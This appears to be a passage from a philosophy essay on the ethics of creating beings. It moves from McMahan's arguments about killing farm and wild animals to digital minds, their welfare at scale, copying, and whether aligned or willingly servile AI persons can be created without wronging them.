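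McMahan agrees that the practice as a whole is good for the animals. But he thinks we must judge each act by the considerations that apply when someone performs it. When the time comes to kill, the animal already exists and has an interest in living. If its meat would provide one meal each for twenty people, they would gain only the difference between the pleasure of eating meat and that of eating plants, for a few minutes. The animal would lose several years of pleasures, including those of eating several times a day. Even if its weak psychological connection to its future greatly reduces the weight of that loss, McMahan thinks the animal's interest is stronger.

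A farmer might reply that these animals can't survive in the wild, so killing them is kinder than releasing them. McMahan answers that anyone who creates a dependent animal for their own purposes takes on a duty to care for it.

McMahan's argument leaves open the possibility of breeding animals whose genes would make them die suddenly, in good health, at the age when their meat tastes best. Nobody would have to kill them, and none of them could have lived longer. McMahan finds it hard to see what would be wrong with this. But it seems wrong to create people who would die at fifty so that others could have their organs, and he admits that this casts some doubt on the animal case. If Frick's principle about choosing the happier child applies to animals, it would favour breeding longer-lived animals instead.

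In the 2025 article, McMahan accepts that animals can be replaceable in principle, because he now recognises a reason to create happy beings, though a weaker one than the reason to benefit existing beings. He gives no figures for the weights, but the hen example shows how much depends on them. The first hen loses 30 units by being killed at two, and her successors gain 30 between them. If her weak connection to her future reduces her loss to a fifth, it counts as 6. If the benefits of being created count for a tenth, the successors' lives count as 3, and the hen should live unless the diners' pleasure makes up the difference. If those benefits count for a third, the successors' lives count as 10, which outweighs her loss. McMahan also relies on moral constraints against killing to protect persons, and he holds that these constraints are weaker for beings with lower moral status.

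### Wild animals

Most animals do not live on farms, and many of them die soon after birth. In species that have a great many young, most of the young must die early for the population to stay the same size. If a pair of fish has a thousand young, for example, on average only two survive to replace their parents, and the other 998 die early, perhaps from hunger or predation.

If those short lives are bad, the procreation asymmetry gives a reason not to create them, and the two good lives give no reason on the other side. Suppose each survivor has a life worth 50 units. The verdict on creating the whole brood then depends on how bad the short lives are, and on whether one animal's happiness can cancel another's misery, as Mogensen's argument suggests:

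| Welfare of each short life | Sum for the brood | Total view | Asymmetry, no canceling between lives | Asymmetry, with canceling between lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | For | Neither | Neither |
| −0.05 | 50.1 | For | Against | Neither |
| −0.2 | −99.6 | Against | Against | Against |

Nobody knows which row is right. A newly hatched fish may feel nothing, and then its death involves no suffering. If it does feel something, it may have a few pleasant hours before a quick death, or starve for days. *The Meat Eaters* (McMahan 2010) describes "a vast, unceasing slaughter" beneath the calm surface of nature. But we can't tell from the number of animals that predators kill whether those animals' lives were bad overall. Singer allows that there may be more misery than happiness in the actual universe, without claiming that there is. We can also infer much less from the arithmetic about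 elephants, which have few calves, than about fish.

The uncertainty matters for diet too. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Logic of the larder* credits Carl Shulman with noticing a tension in campaigning for vegan diets while worrying about wild animals. If wild lives are mostly bad and a vegan diet allows more of them, the diet will increase the number of bad lives. Someone who accepts both claims might prefer to improve conditions on farms. If wild lives are mostly good, then on the total view the extra animals count in favour of the vegan diet, and the larder argument supports giving up meat.

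As McMahan explains Christopher Belshaw's version of the asymmetry, Belshaw thinks pleasures can't make up for suffering unless the being desires them in advance, which most animals can't do. Any suffering is then a reason not to create an animal, and a reason to kill it if it already exists, however much pleasure it would have. This argument doesn't need the premise that most wild lives are bad. McMahan's earlier discussion of pets suggests why its conclusion is hard to accept. Owners put their pets through painful operations because they think the good years afterwards are worth it for the animal.

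## What follows for digital minds?

Eve's button is a fantasy for a human couple, but it may be fairly realistic for digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and could have welfare. Whoever owns the program could create another such mind by starting another copy. The owner would have to pay for hardware and electricity, but nobody would have to go through a pregnancy or bring up a child. Chappell's explanation of why human procreation is optional therefore doesn't apply. If there is a requiring reason to create happy beings, the owner would have far fewer excuses than a couple for not acting on it.

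### More welfare from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could get much more welfare than human beings out of the same resources. They call a being that can do this a *super-beneficiary*, and describe several ways in which people might produce one:

- **Copying.** Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly, and the copy is a mature mind from the start.
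- **Low living costs.** Digital minds need no food, and virtual goods are cheap. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- **Stronger pleasures.** Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains.
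- **Easy preferences.** If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, designers could give a mind a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

The last of these is the least convincing. On Singer's debit view, for instance, satisfying a newly created preference only cancels the debit incurred by creating it. But copying and low living costs matter on almost any theory of welfare.

Human-sized minds may not be the most efficient either. If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare for a given budget, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do.

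### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a hundred people exist, each with welfare 50, and nobody else has ever lived. A government can spend its budget on helping these people, supporting ten more people, or running digital minds of two kinds. Suppose also that human and digital welfare can be measured on the same scale. The figures are invented.

| Use of the budget | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
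| Raise the hundred people to 60 | 6,000 | 60 |
| Add ten people at 50 | 5,500 | 50 |
| Add a hundred digital minds at 500 | 55,000 | 275 |
| Add a thousand simpler digital minds at 60 | 65,000 | 59.1 |

On the total view, creating the thousand simpler minds is best, which is a step towards the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, creating the hundred minds at 500 is best, and adding the thousand simpler minds is worse than helping the existing people. On either view, a maximiser has a duty to spend the whole budget on digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on many views that count new good lives as an important value, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe because the future would lose most of its potential value.

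Person-affecting views on which nobody has a reason to create happy beings favour the first option, because it is the only one that benefits people who will exist anyway. If digital minds would leave existing people worse off, such views may imply a duty not to create them. But such a duty would protect only people who will exist whatever the government does. It wouldn't protect later generations, because creating digital minds would affect which human beings are born (the non-identity problem).

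Some asymmetric views do give a reason to create happy digital minds. If miserable minds will exist in any case, and happiness in some lives can offset misery in others, people may have a duty to create enough happy minds to keep the future's net welfare above zero. They would have no reason to create those minds in an otherwise happy world. Shulman and Bostrom connect this idea with work by the philosopher Teruji Thomas.

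### What people would owe the new minds

Now suppose that the government has created the hundred minds at 500 and receives a second budget, which can raise either each person's welfare by 10 or each digital mind's by 100. Everyone involved already exists, so on the total, average and person-affecting views alike, the first option yields 1,000 units and the second 10,000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a simple utilitarian would go further, transferring all resources to the digital minds and letting humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

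Speed adds to the pressure, because running a mind on faster hardware gives it more years of experience. The gain goes to a mind that already exists, so someone who holds a person-affecting view can't dismiss it as merely adding happy beings.

One might resist this conclusion by giving priority to the worse off, who in this example are the people. Many deontological theories also hold that giving away one's own resources is optional and that taking other people's is wrong. But even ordinary principles cause problems if digital minds multiply quickly. If each digital mind has the same right to a basic income as a person, an equal payment will soon be too small for a person to live on. If each has a vote, they will soon control the government. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that limits on copying might be acceptable, since human societies would surely restrict reproduction if anyone could turn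 garden debris into a baby every few minutes.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues from these later claims against creating such beings. His argument resembles the backward induction in the case of Frank and the medicine. Someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway has a reason not to create the new minds if she foresees that they will have the stronger claim to the second budget.

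Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because an economy with digital minds would be enormously richer than ours. The difficulty is ensuring that neither side breaks the agreement later.

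### When might digital minds arrive, and how many?

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds*, including researchers on digital minds, AI and philosophy, and a few professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those whose capacity for welfare is roughly equal to a human's or greater. The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will create one. The median probability that one will be created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

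Participants then assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimated how soon all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans:

| Humans matched | Median time after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year |
| 1 million | 2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years |

A capacity for welfare includes a capacity to suffer, so fast growth in digital minds' total capacity for welfare would strengthen the reasons against creating them as well as the reasons for it. Participants disagreed about whether the minds' welfare would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards thinking it would. Most doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years, so the fast growth they expected would come mainly from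 an increase in the number of minds.

Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The median estimate of the probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among digital-minds researchers and AI experts, but 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems with several outward traits that make them look like candidates for moral concern: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. One estimate starts from likely uses, such as virtual friends and secretaries, and another from the supply of computer chips. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders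 of magnitude. A system could have these traits without having any welfare, so someone who holds the total view can't simply count each one as a happy or miserable life.

### Is a copy a new being?

Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, notes that the number of digital minds depends on what the being with moral status is. It might be a psychologically continuous entity associated with a model, or a particular piece of hardware running the model. Shiller counts minds by role, so one model playing a different friend to each of a hundred users counts as a hundred minds. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or the same person running twice.

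Suppose a digital mind called Ada has welfare 40 and exists alongside a hundred people with welfare 50 each. Someone then starts nine exact copies of Ada, which have the same experiences as she does.

| How one counts the copies | Total | Average | Person-affecting reason to start them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts them | 5,040 | 49.9 | |
| Nine new beings, each at 40 | 5,400 | 49.1 | None |
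| All of them are Ada, and her welfare adds up | 5,400 | 53.5 | Yes, because Ada gains 360 |
| All of them are Ada, and repetition adds nothing | 5,040 | 49.9 | None |

On the total view, all that matters is whether each repeated experience adds to total welfare. On the average view, the copies make the world worse if they are nine new beings and better if they are all Ada with ten times the welfare. On a person-affecting view, starting the copies is like creating Eve if they are new beings, and like benefiting someone who already exists if they are all Ada.

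This is Thornley's fission problem, but digital minds could make it common. Copies whose experiences diverge are harder to count as a single being, so in practice most copies may be new beings.

How we count copies also matters for the ethics of deleting them. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure will lead to outdated minds being erased often and replaced by newer ones on the same hardware. If each copy is a separate being, replacing one raises the same question as killing a hen and hatching another. If all the copies are one being, erasing one while others keep running might not be a death.

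### Aligning a mind and treating it well

So far the digital minds have simply had good lives. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, ask what a company would do to a mind in order to make it safe and useful. To align an AI system is to make its goals match human goals. (This Bradley is Adam Bradley, who did not write the paper about Dr. A and the petri dishes.)

In their story, a company called OpenMind creates Emma, an emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers test her in virtual worlds, sometimes letting her believe she has escaped. When she makes choices they dislike, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. They delete many versions of her, and after billions of years of subjective time they sell copies of her as cheap labour.

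Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including by deceiving, brainwashing, confining, exploiting and creating her. Many of these wrongs seem hard to avoid. For example, testing whether a mind would behave well outside the laboratory may require deceiving it about where it is. Bradley and Saad recommend delaying the creation of such minds until someone has solved these problems, rather than creating them and leaving them unaligned.

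OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good for her overall, and that the only realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad give three answers. Companies probably won't give their systems enough happiness to make up for the harm, just as most people don't pay extra for meat from animals with good lives. Benefits also don't generally erase wrongs. Having helped a colleague get a large pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. And one Emma's happiness can't compensate another Emma whom the engineers deleted.

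These answers work well against deceiving or confining Emma once she exists. OpenMind could then treat her better, so it can't excuse its conduct by saying that she owes it her life. Salt made the same point about pigs. The answers work less well against creating her. If OpenMind would never have created Emma without subjecting her to this process, and her life is good overall, then being created and put through the process is not worse for her than never existing. The non-identity problem arises here because a better-treated mind might have been a different mind.

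On Pummer's theory, creating Emma may still be wrong. She could complain about the mistreatment, and her happiness wouldn't justify it if OpenMind could have waited and created an equally happy mind without the mistreatment.

### Contented servants

Designers might try to avoid mistreating digital minds by making them want whatever people have planned for them. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve human ends. Bradley and Saad describe his later example of the Person-o-matic, a machine that creates artificial people to order at the press of a button. Petersen thinks it is permissible to use the machine to create people who want above all else to serve us.

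Schwitzgebel (2025) disagrees in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*. His example is Klara, the artificial friend who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara has a humanlike mind and lives entirely for a girl called Josie. She is perfectly content, and her existence makes nobody unhappy. Schwitzgebel still calls creating someone like her an atrocity, because her makers left her unable to value herself as an equal.

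This objection already grants that Klara is happy, so saying that her life is good for her doesn't answer it. Schwitzgebel argues that self-respect is valuable in itself. The world seems better if a mind like Klara's recognises its own worth, even if nothing else changes. Schwitzgebel admits that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted AI slaves.

But this argument compares Klara with a similar mind that has self-respect, much as the non-identity case compares the child at 30 with the child at 80. It gives designers a reason to create the self-respecting mind instead of Klara, without showing that creating Klara is worse than creating nobody. Schwitzgebel also compares Klara's design to slavery, but human slaves could have been free, whereas a Klara who wanted independence might have been someone else.

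In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers servants in the most favourable case. They are happy, can leave whenever they like, never have to do anything immoral, and have wanted to serve since they began to exist. Bales argues that creating them still impairs their autonomy, or self-government, in two ways. First, everything they want depends on what somebody else wants, as with a wife whose only aim is to please her husband. Second, their makers chose their desires in order to use them. These considerations give a requiring reason not to create such servants, although other reasons could outweigh it.

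Bales's argument can better handle the non-identity problem, because the wrong lies in how the makers relate to the servant and doesn't depend on the servant being worse off than it would otherwise have been. In one of Bales's supporting examples, a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed student, into becoming industrious. This example is weaker support because Beth loses values she already had, while the servant never had any others.

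A contented servant is also a problem for complaint-based theories, because it will never feel that it has a complaint. Defenders of these theories would have to appeal to complaints the servant could justifiably make, whether or not it wants to make them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want humanlike AI to be free to explore values other than those people might impose. Schwitzgebel compares this to childhood: a contented dishwasher, or a soldier who dies to save a child, should have had years to question the values of their parents and society. Designers would owe humanlike minds a similar period before accepting their service or sacrifice. This duty resembles a parent's and, like Frick's conditional reasons, governs how people should treat a being if they create one, but gives them no reason to create it.

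The philosopher Pruss (2026) raises an objection that better design could not meet. He argues that people make artifacts to serve their own purposes, and that making a person for a purpose treats the person as a mere means, even if the purpose is that the AI should live its own free life. If he is right, creating a digital Eve for the sake of her happiness would be wrong because she would still be made for a purpose. But parents may also have a child so that someone can enjoy a free and happy life, and few people would say that they use the child as a mere means. Pruss would need to explain why making an artifact is different.

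In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin think it is hard to give a satisfying theory of why willing servitude would be wrong. Chomanski argues that creating AI servants with humanlike moral status may well be immoral but should not be a crime, except perhaps when their makers design them to be extremely servile.

### Creating something that may have no welfare

We may not know whether a new system has any welfare. In the budget example, suppose the hundred minds at 500 might have no experiences and no moral status. If we weight each possible result by its probability, the total view favours creating them over helping the existing people only if the probability that they have welfare exceeds 2%. The average view requires a probability above about 4.4%. Below those levels, a government that created them would be spending resources on systems that probably have no welfare instead of on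 people who can certainly benefit.

Uncertainty also weakens reasons *against* creating a system, but it doesn't reverse them. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having welfare. If it does, its lifetime welfare has an 80% chance of being 50 and a 20% chance of being −50. The expected happiness is 4 units and the expected misery is 1. On the total view, there is a reason of strength 3 to create the system. On a version of the asymmetry on which happiness can't cancel the risk of misery, there is a reason of strength 1 not to. If the chance of welfare is only 1%, both reasons shrink to a tenth of their strength. A benefit to users worth 0.5 would then outweigh the expected misery of 0.1, but it would not outweigh the original 1.

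Bradley and Saad argue that even a low probability that a digital mind has moral interests limits how we may treat it. They think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that a brain emulation is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% probability that its interests are comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, the expected harm is enormous if a company runs many copies for many lifetimes. The benefits to users may also grow with the number of copies, but many people deny that such benefits could justify deceiving or tormenting a being that might be a person.

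The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks creating artificial ...", as Mogensen and colleagues put it. The procreation asymmetry supports such caution, whereas the total view also counts the happy lives that a moratorium would prevent or postpone. Waiting could still be best on the total view if it gave people time to learn how to make digital lives go well.

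Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey had mixed opinions about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, but leaned slightly in favour. Some thought it would give people time to prepare, while others worried that it would delay the creation of digital minds until more was at stake. Mogensen and colleagues make a less drastic proposal, which is to build systems with either all or none of the suggested indicators of consciousness, so that fewer fall in between.

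In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly acknowledged that digital minds might arise from current AI development. Anthropic had begun a research programme on the welfare of its models and had published welfare assessments of a model it had already built. Such assessments may help a developer treat an existing system better, but the developer would have to decide whether to create a system with welfare before there was anything to assess.
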